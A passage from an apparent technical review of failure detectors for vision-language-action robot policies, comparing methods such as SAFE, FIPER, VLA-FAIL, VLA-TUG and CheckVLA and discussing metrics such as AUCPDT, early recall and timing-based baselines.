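| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST had a higher F1 than SAFE in all four settings. But for π0 on the real arm, it did worse than raising an alarm in every episode, at every level the paper lists. The team had only 14 successful unaltered episodes and 9 altered ones for calibration in this setting, and 14 is too few for a 5% level. Training the supervisor in simulation and calibrating it on real altered episodes gave an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for training and calibrating on real episodes alone.

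#### How far the false-alarm rate drifted

An average over levels up to 90% includes many settings that would interrupt a large share of successful episodes, so the results at 10% are more relevant to a working robot. For simulated π0, F1 at this level was 0.81 with SAFE and 0.90 with SAFECAST.

These figures also allow an estimate of the actual false-alarm rates. π0 failed in 35.7% of the test episodes, and the paper reports a recall of 1.0 for nearly all of its π0 supervisors in simulation, whatever the level. If recall was 1.0 here too, SAFE raised false alarms in about 27% of successful episodes and SAFECAST in about 13%, compared with the intended 10%. In that case, the changed conditions nearly tripled SAFE's false-alarm rate, and the altered episodes removed most of the excess.

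The paper's significance tests use a measure it calls ROC-AUC, which rose from 0.33 to 0.45 for simulated π0, from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 on the real arm, and from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST. These three gains were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the largest gain, from 0.59 to 0.80 for OpenVLA, was not.

Unlike the AUROC defined above, this ROC-AUC covers only the part of the curve between the tested levels, so values below 0.5 do not mean that a supervisor is worse than chance. It can also be a poor measure of how well a score separates failures from successes, because when recall stays near 1, the area is roughly the width of the range of false-alarm rates across the tested levels.

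#### More variety did not always help

Rajaprakash and colleagues also tried three kinds of lighting, three table surfaces, instructions in the passive voice and instructions with a negation, such as "do not place it anywhere except on the plate". Pooling these variations generally gave worse results than using only extra objects and simple paraphrases. For OpenVLA, combining visual changes with changes in wording raised F1 to 0.959, from 0.922 with visual changes alone. For π0, the combination gave the best F1 but the lowest ROC-AUC, 0.28 compared with 0.47 for visual changes alone.

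The method also requires the team to guess which changes the robot will face. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that performance may still drop under other changes and that their method does not restore the formal guarantee.

### Measures that include timing

Detection time is the moment of the first alarm, usually given as a fraction of the episode's length. *SAFE* averages it over failed episodes and counts each missed failure as 1, the end of the episode. A supervisor that raises an alarm at the start of every episode gets a perfect detection time of zero, so detection time means little without the false-alarm rate.

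Time-weighted accuracy modifies balanced accuracy to reward early detection. Each detected failure counts as one minus its detection time, measured as a fraction of the episode, instead of as one. If a supervisor catches 80% of failures, on average 40% of the way through the episode, and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, its time-weighted accuracy is (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.95)/2 = 0.715. Its balanced accuracy is 0.875.

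#### AUCPDT

Time-weighted accuracy still depends on the threshold. Seligmann and colleagues introduced AUCPDT, the area under the penalised detection time curve, to compare detectors across all thresholds. For each threshold, they calculate the precision *P* and the penalised detection time PDT, which is the mean detection time over all failed episodes, with misses counted as 1. They discard any threshold that another one beats on both precision and time. They then sort the remaining thresholds by precision and add up the area:

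AUCPDT = Σₖ (*P*ₖ − *P*ₖ₋₁) × PDTₖ

Lower values are better. The sum starts at a precision equal to the failure rate, because a detector that always raises an alarm at the start reaches that precision with no delay.

Suppose half of all episodes fail, so the curve starts at a precision of 0.5. One threshold gives a precision of 0.8 and a mean detection time of 0.4, and a stricter one gives a precision of 1.0 and a mean detection time of 0.7. The AUCPDT is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.26.

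The formula does not divide the area by the width of the precision range, so the worst possible score is one minus the failure rate. That is 0.5 in this example, but 0.2 on a task where 80% of episodes fail. AUCPDT is therefore useful for ranking detectors on the same episodes, but not for comparing a detector's performance across tasks with different failure rates.

An advantage of AUCPDT is that nobody has to mark the moment of failure. *SAFE* used human annotators to mark it, and Park and colleagues had the general-purpose model GPT-5.2 label recorded videos. Seligmann and colleagues consider any such moment arbitrary when a policy can retry. But AUCPDT gives an earlier alarm a better score whether or not the robot can still act on it. If a cup falls to the floor halfway through an episode, an alarm 60% of the way through scores better than one at 80%, although both may be too late to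 save the attempt.

#### Recall while recovery is still possible

A stricter form of recall counts a failure as caught only if the alarm comes while the episode can still succeed. If a supervisor raises an alarm in eight of ten failed episodes, but in only five while recovery is still possible, its ordinary recall is 80% and its stricter recall is 50%.

Finding the end of that window requires experiments. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) restores saved simulator states from failed OpenVLA episodes and runs the policy four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. The last tested state from which the policy can still succeed marks the point of no return. Covering 51 failures took 3,509 extra runs. The evaluation of early warnings uses only the 25 failures with a clear point of no return before step 420 of 520, because runs restarted later may fail for lack of time.

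Four runs per state give a rough estimate. If the policy has a 30% chance of success from a given state, all four runs will fail about 24% of the time. The result also depends on what the robot does after the alarm, since a reset or a scripted retreat may succeed where the policy alone would fail. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the window for a stated set of interventions.

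### When a clock looks like a good supervisor

Many simulators stop an episode when the robot succeeds and let failed episodes run to the time limit. A program that only counts steps can therefore detect failures by raising an alarm once nearly all successful episodes would have ended, but this leaves little time for a correction.

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) calibrated and scored such a clock the same way as FIPER on five tasks. The last column counts only episodes still running at a quarter of the maximum length and only alarms raised by then. A clock always scores 0.5 on that test, because it treats all remaining episodes alike.

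| Task | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, clock | Time-weighted accuracy, FIPER | Time-weighted accuracy, clock | Balanced accuracy at a quarter, FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 | 0.547 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.533 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 | 0.669 |
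| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 | Too few episodes |

The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four tasks without using any sensor. Its time-weighted accuracy was never higher than FIPER's, because its alarms came late. At a quarter of the maximum length, FIPER was better than chance on Sorting and Stacking, but not on PushT.

A test with the VLA GR00T N1.7 confirmed the cause. Over 816 new episodes, changing only the rule for when an episode ends raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965.

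Before running any detector, researchers can calculate an upper limit on the balanced accuracy of detectors that use only elapsed time. At each step, they subtract the share of failed episodes that have already ended from the share of successful episodes that have. If *D* is the largest difference, the limit is (1 + *D*)/2. For example, if 90% of successful episodes and no failed ones have ended by step 30, the limit is at least 0.95. *EgoOddball* reports a limit of 0.76 or higher in 21 of 25 published sets of episodes, some of them from real robots.

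*SAFE* avoids much of the problem in its LIBERO results by calculating AUROC only up to the length of the shortest episode in each task. Within a task, a clock then gives every episode the same score. But a clock still reached an AUROC of 0.587 when *EgoOddball* pooled the tasks, because differences between tasks remained. On four of FIPER's tasks, the shortest episode covers only 16 to 24% of the maximum length, so cutting there would discard most of a full-length episode and could remove the step at which a later grasp fails.

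## Can the policy's own signals reveal a coming failure?

The base policy's normal computation produces useful evidence about failure. To choose the next movements, a VLA converts the camera images and the instruction into long lists of numbers, called internal features. These features may change when the robot enters a situation that the policy handles badly. The proposed movements may change too, because a policy that is no longer following the task may switch between plans from one action chunk to the next. Both signals exist before the arm executes the chunk, so a supervisor that reads them might raise an alarm before anything looks wrong on camera.

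Such a supervisor can be very small, because the base policy has already processed the images. *SAFE* reports that its detector adds less than a millisecond to each policy call, under 1% of the inference time of the VLAs π0 and π0-FAST. But features only have meaning within the model that produced them, so a new base policy needs a new supervisor. A supervisor like SAFE also needs new successful and failed episodes.

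### How SAFE reads the hidden features

SAFE first recorded the features of π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, the ten long tasks in LIBERO, and plotted them in two dimensions. Features from failing episodes gathered in one region of the plot, even though the tasks had different objects and instructions. In one episode, the features stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot, and then moved into it. If failures produce similar features across tasks, a supervisor trained on some tasks can detect failures on others.

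SAFE takes the hidden vector *e*ₜ from the VLA's final layer, just before the model turns it into movements. The team tested two small networks that convert this vector into a risk score:

- The MLP version, a simple network without memory, gives each vector a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values so far: *s*ₜ = σ(*g*(*e*₁)) + … + σ(*g*(*e*ₜ)). Here *g* is the network and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1.
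- The LSTM version, a network that carries a memory from step to step, reads the vectors in order and outputs one score between 0 and 1.

Each training episode has a single label, success or failure. Training raises the score at every step of a failed episode and lowers it at every step of a successful one.

To test whether the supervisor works on new tasks, the team trained it on seven LIBERO-10 tasks and held out the other three. In SIMPLER, the team held out one of four tasks for each robot. The table gives AUROC on the held-out tasks. The last column gives the scores of a simpler method that compares the current vector with stored vectors from successful and failed episodes.

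| Base policy and test suite | SAFE (MLP) | SAFE (LSTM) | Distance to stored vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| π0, SIMPLER | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Most of SAFE's lead comes from SIMPLER, where each split has only one unseen task per robot. On LIBERO alone, both versions of SAFE average 0.76 and the stored vectors average 0.75. The features clearly contain information about failure, but on LIBERO the trained network extracts little more of it than a distance measure does. The probabilities a VLA assigns to its own action tokens are much less informative. For the two VLAs that output such tokens, scores from these probabilities average between 0.54 and 0.62 on unseen tasks.

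SAFE also tested π0-FAST on a real Franka arm with 13 tasks, three of them held out, and the MLP version did best. Park and colleagues later tested SAFE on another real arm, with π0.5 as the base policy. On unseen tasks, the MLP version had a balanced accuracy of 0.80 for the cube tasks and 0.88 for the kitchen tasks, while the LSTM version had 0.71 and 0.60. The two versions were almost equal in simulation, so the choice of network seems to matter more on some robots and tasks than SAFE's averages suggest.

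### Signals that need no failed episodes

Collecting failures takes time and can damage the robot or its surroundings. Some supervisors therefore learn only what normal operation looks like.

#### Disagreement between successive chunks

When the robot executes only part of each chunk, successive chunks overlap in time. If the policy is following a steady plan, they should agree where they overlap. A simple comparison can mislead, however, because a policy may choose at random between two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right.

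Sentinel (Agia et al., 2024) deals with this by sampling many chunks at each prediction. Its detector, STAC, measures the statistical distance between the old and new samples where they overlap in time, and sums these distances over the episode. In a simulated task where two mobile robots close a box, STAC caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful episodes. Three detectors based only on the unfamiliarity of camera images raised false alarms in every successful episode with altered boxes. The policy could handle many unfamiliar boxes, so unfamiliarity alone was a poor sign of failure.

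STAC was designed for small policies, and sampling from a VLA is slow. *SAFE* reports that π0-FAST takes 2.2 times as long to generate ten action samples as one. With ten samples, STAC had an AUROC of 0.85 for π0-FAST on unseen LIBERO tasks but only 0.48 for π0, which is no better than chance. STAC also adds up distances over an episode, so longer episodes tend to get higher scores. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* compared running totals with totals over a short window and concluded that running totals detect failed episodes mainly because those episodes last longer, which means STAC works partly like the clock described in the previous section.

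#### Unfamiliar features and uncertain actions together

FIPER, the detector presented in that paper, raises an alarm only when the features are unfamiliar and the actions are uncertain.

It measures unfamiliarity with two networks that both take the policy's image features as input. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output on successful episodes. Their outputs differ more when the features are unfamiliar, so the size of the difference serves as the score.

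FIPER measures uncertainty by sampling a batch of chunks, sorting the predicted gripper positions into bins and calculating the entropy, which is high when the samples scatter over many bins. Variance would be a worse measure because it is large when half the samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, even though both plans are clear. The entropy stays fairly low in that case because the samples fall into a few bins.

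Requiring both signals greatly reduced false alarms. Averaged over five tasks, FIPER caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful episodes. When either signal was enough, it caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95% of successes. Even 35% is far above the chosen false-alarm levels of 1 to 10%. One reason is that the time-varying threshold, which had the best overall score, has no conformal guarantee. With a threshold that has the guarantee, FIPER caught 72% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successes. The successful test episodes also included altered objects and positions, which the guarantee does not cover.

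FIPER's tests used policies that each perform a single task. When Park and colleagues applied FIPER's entropy score alone to three VLAs, balanced accuracy on unseen tasks was only 0.59 to 0.61.

#### Chunk consistency and last-layer distance

VLA-FAIL, by Seligmann and colleagues, avoids repeated sampling. Its first detector compares the chunk that the robot is about to execute with the unused part of the previous one. For a single coordinate, such as the gripper's left-right position, the score is

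*c*ₜ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ(old) − *a*ᵢ(new)| / *v*ₜ

where *n* is the number of overlapping steps and *v*ₜ is the range of positions in the overlapping part of the new chunk. A minimum value for *v*ₜ keeps the score from exploding when the arm is almost still. Dividing by the range makes a given disagreement count more during slow, precise movements. The full detector averages the score over three coordinates.

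For example, the old chunk may place the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 cm over the next three steps. If the new chunk gives 10, 13 and 14 cm, the mean difference is 0.33 cm, the range is 4 cm and the score is 0.08. If the new chunk instead reverses direction and gives 10, 8 and 6 cm, the mean difference is 4 cm and the score is 1.

Since a good policy sometimes changes its plan, VLA-FAIL smooths the scores:

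*s*ₜ = 0.9 *s*ₜ₋₁ + 0.1 *c*ₜ

One reversal raises the smoothed score from 0.08 to only 0.17, while five in a row raise it to 0.46. Smoothing prevents a single reversal from triggering an alarm, but it delays detection when the policy has lost control.

The second detector measures how far the last-layer features lie from those in the VLA's fine-tuning data. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. Preparing it took about an hour of computation per VLA on one task and required no failed episodes. But the user needs the fine-tuning data, which is not always available for a VLA from another organisation.

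VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold, which is the opposite of FIPER's reasoning. Chunk consistency detected failures well when the robot moved jerkily, while the distance score often did better when the robot repeated an action endlessly or fell back on a default movement. The table shows average precision on four of the six real tasks with π0.5.

| Task | Chunk consistency | Last-layer distance | Combined |
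|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Drawer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The combination did better than the weaker detector on all four tasks but beat the stronger one only on Cups. It is a reasonable choice when nobody knows in advance how the policy will fail. But it can raise more false alarms, because two detectors with a false-alarm rate of 5% each can reach almost 10% together. VLA-FAIL added 1.3% to the running time of π0.5 and 2.2% to that of X-VLA, a smaller VLA.

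*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gets another signal of this kind by making small changes to a VLA's weights and measuring how much the resulting actions differ.

### When did the failure begin?

SAFE labels each training episode as a success or a failure, but doesn't mark when the failure happened. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE labels the good grasp as part of a failure. Almost identical grasps in successful episodes get the opposite label, so the supervisor trains on contradictory examples.

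The published loss for the MLP version makes this worse. The score is a running total, so in a 100-step episode the first step's value enters all 100 totals and the last step's enters only one. Training raises the totals of a failed episode, which gives the first step 100 times the weight of the last, although the first step is the least likely to show a problem. Park and colleagues instead describe SAFE's weights as increasing with time, so the released code may differ from the formula.

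#### Finding the moment from outcomes alone

Hide-and-Seek, the method by Park and colleagues, keeps the episode labels but changes what the network must learn from them. Its first loss compares only the highest score in a failed episode with the highest score in a successful one:

*L* = max(0, *m* − max *s*(failed) + max *s*(successful))

For π0, the margin *m* is 1. If the highest score is 0.7 in the failed episode and 0.4 in the successful one, the loss is 1 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.7. Training reduces the loss by raising the failed episode's peak and lowering the successful episode's peak. The loss doesn't depend on where the peak occurs in the failed episode, so the network can give the good grasp a low score and the drop a high one.

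The second loss treats the step where the score rises most sharply as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after that step above the average before it. This works only once the first loss has given the scores a useful shape. On LIBERO, the second loss alone gave a balanced accuracy of about 0.6 for both VLAs tested, while the two losses together gave 0.84 for OpenVLA and 0.89 for π0.

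Hide-and-Seek had a higher balanced accuracy than the MLP version of SAFE on unseen tasks in all five settings:

| Base policy and tasks | SAFE (MLP) | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| π0.5, VLABench (simulated) | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Park and colleagues also trained their own network with the episode label at every step, keeping the other settings the same. This lowered balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points for both OpenVLA and π0, which is good evidence that the labels cause much of the difficulty. On familiar cube tasks, however, SAFE scored slightly higher than Hide-and-Seek (0.99 versus 0.97).

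#### Asking people to label a few episodes

*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses a small number of human labels for individual steps. It first trains a network on rough labels that a program calculates from how much successive action chunks disagree and how large the movements are. People then label the training episodes about which the network is most uncertain, marking when the robot first clearly goes off course and when it recovers, if it does. They label 15% of the episodes from three familiar tasks, which is at most 23 episodes.

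The benefit depended on the base policy. The table gives AUROC on seven unseen LIBERO-10 tasks for the better SAFE version and the MLP version of FailureSpot. "Steps" measures how well the scores separate normal steps from failing ones.

| Base policy | Episodes, SAFE | Episodes, FailureSpot | Steps, SAFE | Steps, FailureSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| π0-FAST | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
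| OpenVLA | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

For π0-FAST, the gain over the best existing method was small, because a density-based detector that learned from episode labels already reached 0.81 on episodes. For OpenVLA, there was no gain on unseen tasks. Ma, Liu and Zhu suggest this is because OpenVLA outputs one movement at a time, so it has no overlapping chunks to compare. SAFE learned from only three tasks here, compared with seven in its own LIBERO tests, which may partly explain its lower scores.

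### Learning from the steps before a failure

FailureSpot labels every step after the start of a failure as failing, so its network trains on many examples of robots that have already gone wrong. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, argue that this teaches a supervisor to recognise failures that have already begun rather than predict them. Their supervisor, VLA-TUG, trains on each failed episode only up to the moment of failure. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, labelled the time and kind of each failure from video, at a cost of about one cent per failed episode.

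VLA-TUG reads features from the part of the VLA that processes images and language. An LSTM turns these features into a risk score and a predicted failure type. This step adds 0.12 milliseconds to a policy call of 54 milliseconds.

To score early warnings, Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the labelled failure time. They plot the share of failures caught, or early recall, against the false-alarm rate up to 40%, and report the area under the curve as a percentage of the maximum. A supervisor that raised alarms at random at the start of episodes would score 20. The table shows results on unseen tasks, with a dash where a method has no results. LIBERO-X is a larger simulated suite that varies the tasks more widely.

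| Unseen tasks | VLA-TUG | SAFE (LSTM) | SAFE (MLP) | FailureSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 39.9 | 36.2 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T N1.7 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 44.7 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 | 20.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 | 26.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 39.0 | 30.1 | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| Real arm | 25.8 | 25.1 | 20.2 | – |

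VLA-TUG's clearest advantage on LIBERO-X is on new skills, such as pushing a button when no training task involved one. The way its training data is labeled explains much of this advantage. When the team trained the same network with the failure label on every step of a failed episode, its score on new skills fell from 39.0 to 21.6. FailureSpot's low scores are less certain evidence because its code is not public, so Podolinsky and colleagues had to rebuild it from the paper.

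On the real arm, every method scores close to random alarms. Early warning is evidently much harder than the AUROC and balanced accuracy figures suggest, because those also count late alarms as correct.

The team also set thresholds to limit both false alarms and missed early warnings, which requires failed calibration episodes with known failure times. On LIBERO-X, they asked for at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% early recall. The procedure found a suitable threshold in 7 of 14 runs and returned none in the other seven. In the runs with a threshold, VLA-TUG gave early warning of 37% of failures on unseen tasks and raised false alarms in 15.5% of successes.

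#### Naming the kind of failure

A robot could respond better if it knew what kind of failure was coming, because a poor grasp and a wrong object call for different corrections. VLA-TUG chooses among ten kinds of failure, including a poor grasp, a wrong object, a wrong destination and a lack of progress. Its evaluation on LIBERO-X merges rare kinds, leaving seven groups in most tests, where random guessing would score about 14%. Accuracy is calculated for each group at VLA-TUG's first alarm, then averaged across groups.

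The best version, trained with the failure label on whole episodes, identified the right failure group in 39.3% of cases on familiar tasks and 25.9% on unseen ones in the split with new tasks. Its highest figures across all LIBERO-X splits were 39.7% and 29.9%. The standard version, which gives earlier warnings, reached at most 35.6% and 25.5%. Training on steps after a failure seems to help the network identify the kind of failure, but it makes the network worse at predicting failures.

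The standard version's three most likely groups included the right one 59.9% of the time on unseen tasks in the new-task split, compared with 42.9% for guessing. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest preparing for the riskiest of the three. That may be sensible when the choice is between stopping and continuing, but a robot that has to pick a specific correction would often pick the wrong one. On the real arm, with five groups, accuracy fell from 54.3% on familiar tasks to 21.7% on unseen ones, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

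### When the policy is confidently wrong

The main objection to these supervisors is that a policy can fail without showing uncertainty. In the lime episode, the arm moves towards the plate as if the grasp had worked. Successive chunks may agree perfectly because they are part of the same smooth movement. The same can happen when the policy reaches steadily for the wrong object, and wrong objects account for 37% of the failures in Podolinsky and colleagues' LIBERO-X data.

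In tests by Agia and colleagues where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, STAC caught only 44% of failures. Adding a VLM that watched the video for progress raised this to 93%, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7%. The VLM was much slower, with GPT-4o taking 14 seconds on average to respond. That delay may be acceptable for a stalled robot but not for one about to knock something over. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can also miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

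Steady behaviour can mislead a supervisor. Ma, Liu and Zhu found that π0 often repeats a failed grasp with very similar action chunks. When they trained a network only on labels calculated from chunk disagreement and movement size, its AUROC for π0 on unseen tasks was 0.30 to 0.35, so it usually gave failed episodes lower risk scores than successful ones.

Supervisors that learn from failed episodes have a better chance of detecting failures when the policy is confident, because they can associate confident behaviour with a bad outcome. *SAFE* shows examples from unseen tasks in which OpenVLA and π0 missed a grasp, carried on to the placing movement and triggered an alarm. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often SAFE succeeds in such cases. CheckVLA's measurement of confidently wrong episodes gives a better idea of the size of the problem (see "Can a world model tell that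 an action is going wrong?").

The policy's signals are also limited by when it last processed an image. When the policy outputs the chunk that closes the gripper, its features may show that the approach is badly aligned, but they can't reflect a slip until the policy processes an image taken after contact. RESCUE tests whether alarms from a SAFE-style monitor come early enough to improve task success (see "When do alarms raise task completion, and when do they lower it?").

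One response is to train the policy itself to be less confident when it is likely to fail. *CalVLA* (2026) does this using task outcomes, without a separate detector. After training, the policy's confidence separated failures from successes better than several methods that left the policy unchanged, but it is unclear whether it beats a simple linear readout of the features. The training also lowered the policy's mean task success, a drawback that a separate supervisor avoids if it only observes.

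## Can a world model tell that an action is going wrong?

A world model predicts what the robot will observe next, given its planned actions. A supervisor can compare these predictions with the camera images that arrive while an action chunk runs. For example, if the gripper has closed on a cup and the next movements raise the arm, the cup should rise too. If it stays on the table, the action has gone wrong, even if the policy was confident when it output the chunk.

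The comparison has to include the robot's actions because an image alone often doesn't show whether something is wrong. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object resting on a table. This is normal before a grasp, a sign of a missed grasp once the arm has lifted, and correct after the robot has put the object down.

The cameras keep recording while a chunk runs, so a world-model supervisor can detect a slip before the next policy call.

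### Screening a chunk before it runs

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead judges each chunk of five proposed actions before the robot executes it. The model takes the instruction, the camera image, the robot's state and the chunk, and outputs the probability that the chunk is valid. If the probability is below 0.275, the policy samples another chunk. If every sample fails the check, the robot executes the one with the highest predicted value. The training labels come from a critic, a network that learned through reinforcement learning to estimate how well an attempt will go. The team lowered the critic's estimate for chunks that came shortly before a collision or a drop.

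On LIBERO, Pre-VLA raised the mean success rate of the VLA RynnVLA-002 from 30.79% to 37.62%, with 10,000 episodes in each of four task groups. Choosing at random among several sampled action chunks gave no consistent gain, so the improvement came from the screening, not the extra samples. RynnVLA-002 was unusually weak on its own, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the cleaning of its training data. On six tasks where RynnVLA-002 did well, Pre-VLA still raised success from 86.5% to 90.7%.

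In a test on labelled chunks, Pre-VLA accepted 2.0% of the invalid ones and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones. Each check takes about 184 milliseconds. With resampling included, the mean time per decision rose from 614 to 1,098 milliseconds. All the robot tests were in simulation.

Pre-VLA does not predict images, but *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) uses a world model at this stage to predict the results of several candidate action chunks. If the predictions disagree, the robot executes fewer actions before it plans again.

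Screening cannot catch a slip that happens after the chunk has passed the check. It also depends on predictions that cannot yet be checked against reality. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same policies inside seven world models and in reference environments, and selected pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate dropped sharply. On RoboTwin, a simulated suite for two-armed robots, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the drop. These models had to simulate whole attempts, but a supervisor that predicts less than a second ahead has an easier task because each new image corrects its starting point.

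### How CheckVLA checks a running chunk

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a world-model supervisor to a policy based on the VLA π0.5. The policy controls a wheeled robot with an arm in RoboCasa365, a larger version of RoboCasa with 365 household tasks. It outputs 50 actions at a time and the robot executes ten per second, so without a supervisor the robot acts for five seconds between policy calls. CheckVLA can therefore help more here than it could on a robot that already replans every second.

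The supervisor repeats five steps while the chunk runs:

1. A frozen image encoder, V-JEPA 2-AC, turns each new observation into a list of features.
2. The world model takes the latest features, the remaining actions and the robot's expected joint positions, and predicts the features up to eight steps ahead. It starts again from every new observation, which keeps prediction errors from building up.
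3. When the next observation arrives, the supervisor measures the distance *d* between the predicted and actual features. It then standardises this gap as (*d* − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and spread of the gap in successful episodes.
4. A small network called the risk head takes the standardised gaps from the last 32 steps and outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. It also receives the position in the chunk, the time since the last new chunk and a short summary of earlier progress.
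5. If the score exceeds a threshold that varies with time, the supervisor raises an alarm. Conformal calibration sets this threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate per episode.

As an invented example, if successful episodes have a mean gap of 0.04 and a spread of 0.01, a gap of 0.07 has a standardised value of 3. A single large gap is weak evidence of failure, because contact or a briefly hidden object can also cause one. The risk head uses the history to pick out gaps that persist or grow.

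#### From a slip to new actions

Liu and colleagues illustrate the timing with a schematic episode. At step 15, the object slips in the gripper. The risk score rises and crosses the threshold at step 20, and the supervisor requests new actions from the policy. The policy typically takes 0.29 seconds, or about three steps, to produce them, so the robot still executes the old actions for steps 20, 21 and 22. The new actions start at step 23. Without the supervisor, the policy would have received its next image at step 50. The correction begins 0.8 seconds after the slip instead of 3.5 seconds.

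The policy can only replace actions that the robot will not have executed by the time the new ones are ready. CheckVLA therefore keeps the old actions for steps 20 to 22 as the first three actions in the new chunk, and the policy generates the rest to follow them. If the policy takes longer than planned, the robot skips the new actions whose time has passed.

The actions after that are a blend of the old plan and the new one. At position *h* of the new chunk, counted from the alarm, the old plan has the weight

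*W* = exp(−1.38*e*) × exp(−λ(*h* − 3))

where *e* is the amount by which the standardised risk exceeds its threshold, and λ is 0.9 for the arm and 0.6 for the wheels. With *e* = 0.18, the first new action has a weight of 0.78 on the old plan. With *e* = 1.74, the weight is only 0.09, so a stronger alarm allows a larger correction. For the arm, the weight falls by more than half at each step. Even after a weak alarm it is down to 0.05 three steps later, so the old plan mostly smooths the changeover.

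The policy also receives up to eight stored key moments from earlier in the episode, because a new plan based only on the current image might repeat or undo finished work. Without them, the robot undid 1.34 completed subgoals per episode, compared with 0.18 in the full system.

### Does the supervisor use the actions?

A world-model supervisor might only react to unusual images. To test this, Liu and colleagues ran 1,080 episodes of 12 multi-step tasks and disturbed each episode by pushing an object or the robot's base, briefly shifting a joint, or moving an object. They counted an alarm as timely only if it came after the disturbance and left time for the new actions to start while at least one tested repair could still work. All the detectors in the table had a 5% false-alarm target and used the same repair method.

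| Signal | Timely recall | Task success after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| World model with actions | 77.9% | 47.6% |
| Policy's internal features | 68.6% | 43.7% |
| Disagreement among sampled chunks | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| World model without actions | 48.6% | 35.2% |
| World model trained on shuffled actions | 37.9% | 31.0% |
| No supervisor | – | 28.6% |

Removing the actions lowered timely recall by 29 percentage points. Shuffling them, so that the model learned to link actions with the wrong outcomes, lowered it by 40 points. This is strong evidence that the supervisor depends on the link between action and outcome. Timely recall also fell to 62.8% when the predictions did not restart at each observation, and to 66.1% when the supervisor used only the current gap.

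The comparison with the policy's own signals is closer than the table suggests, because those detectors received a new score only when the policy generated a chunk, every five seconds. When Liu and colleagues recalculated the feature-based score at every observation, its timely recall rose to 73.1%, within 5 points of CheckVLA. But this took 382 extra policy evaluations per episode and about 0.34 seconds per score, too slow for a robot that acts every tenth of a second. CheckVLA's monitor usually needs 12 milliseconds, so its practical advantage is partly speed.

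#### The confidently wrong episodes

As the previous section noted, policies can fail without showing uncertainty. Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens in episodes without added disturbances. They grouped the episodes by two signals, the policy's uncertainty when it output the action chunk and the world-model risk, each with its own calibrated threshold.

| Policy uncertainty | World-model risk | Share of episodes | Failure rate | Share of all failures | Rescue rate |
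|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 52% | 12% | 25.2% | 6% |
| High | Low | 14% | 18% | 10.2% | 11% |
| Low | High | 25% | 48% | 48.4% | 31% |
| High | High | 9% | 45% | 16.2% | 29% |

The confidently wrong group, with low policy uncertainty and high world-model risk, contained 25% of the episodes and 48.4% of the failures. In 76% of these cases, there was still time to recover. Policy uncertainty was a poor guide to failure. The 23% of all episodes where it was high contained only 26% of the failures, little more than random selection would give.

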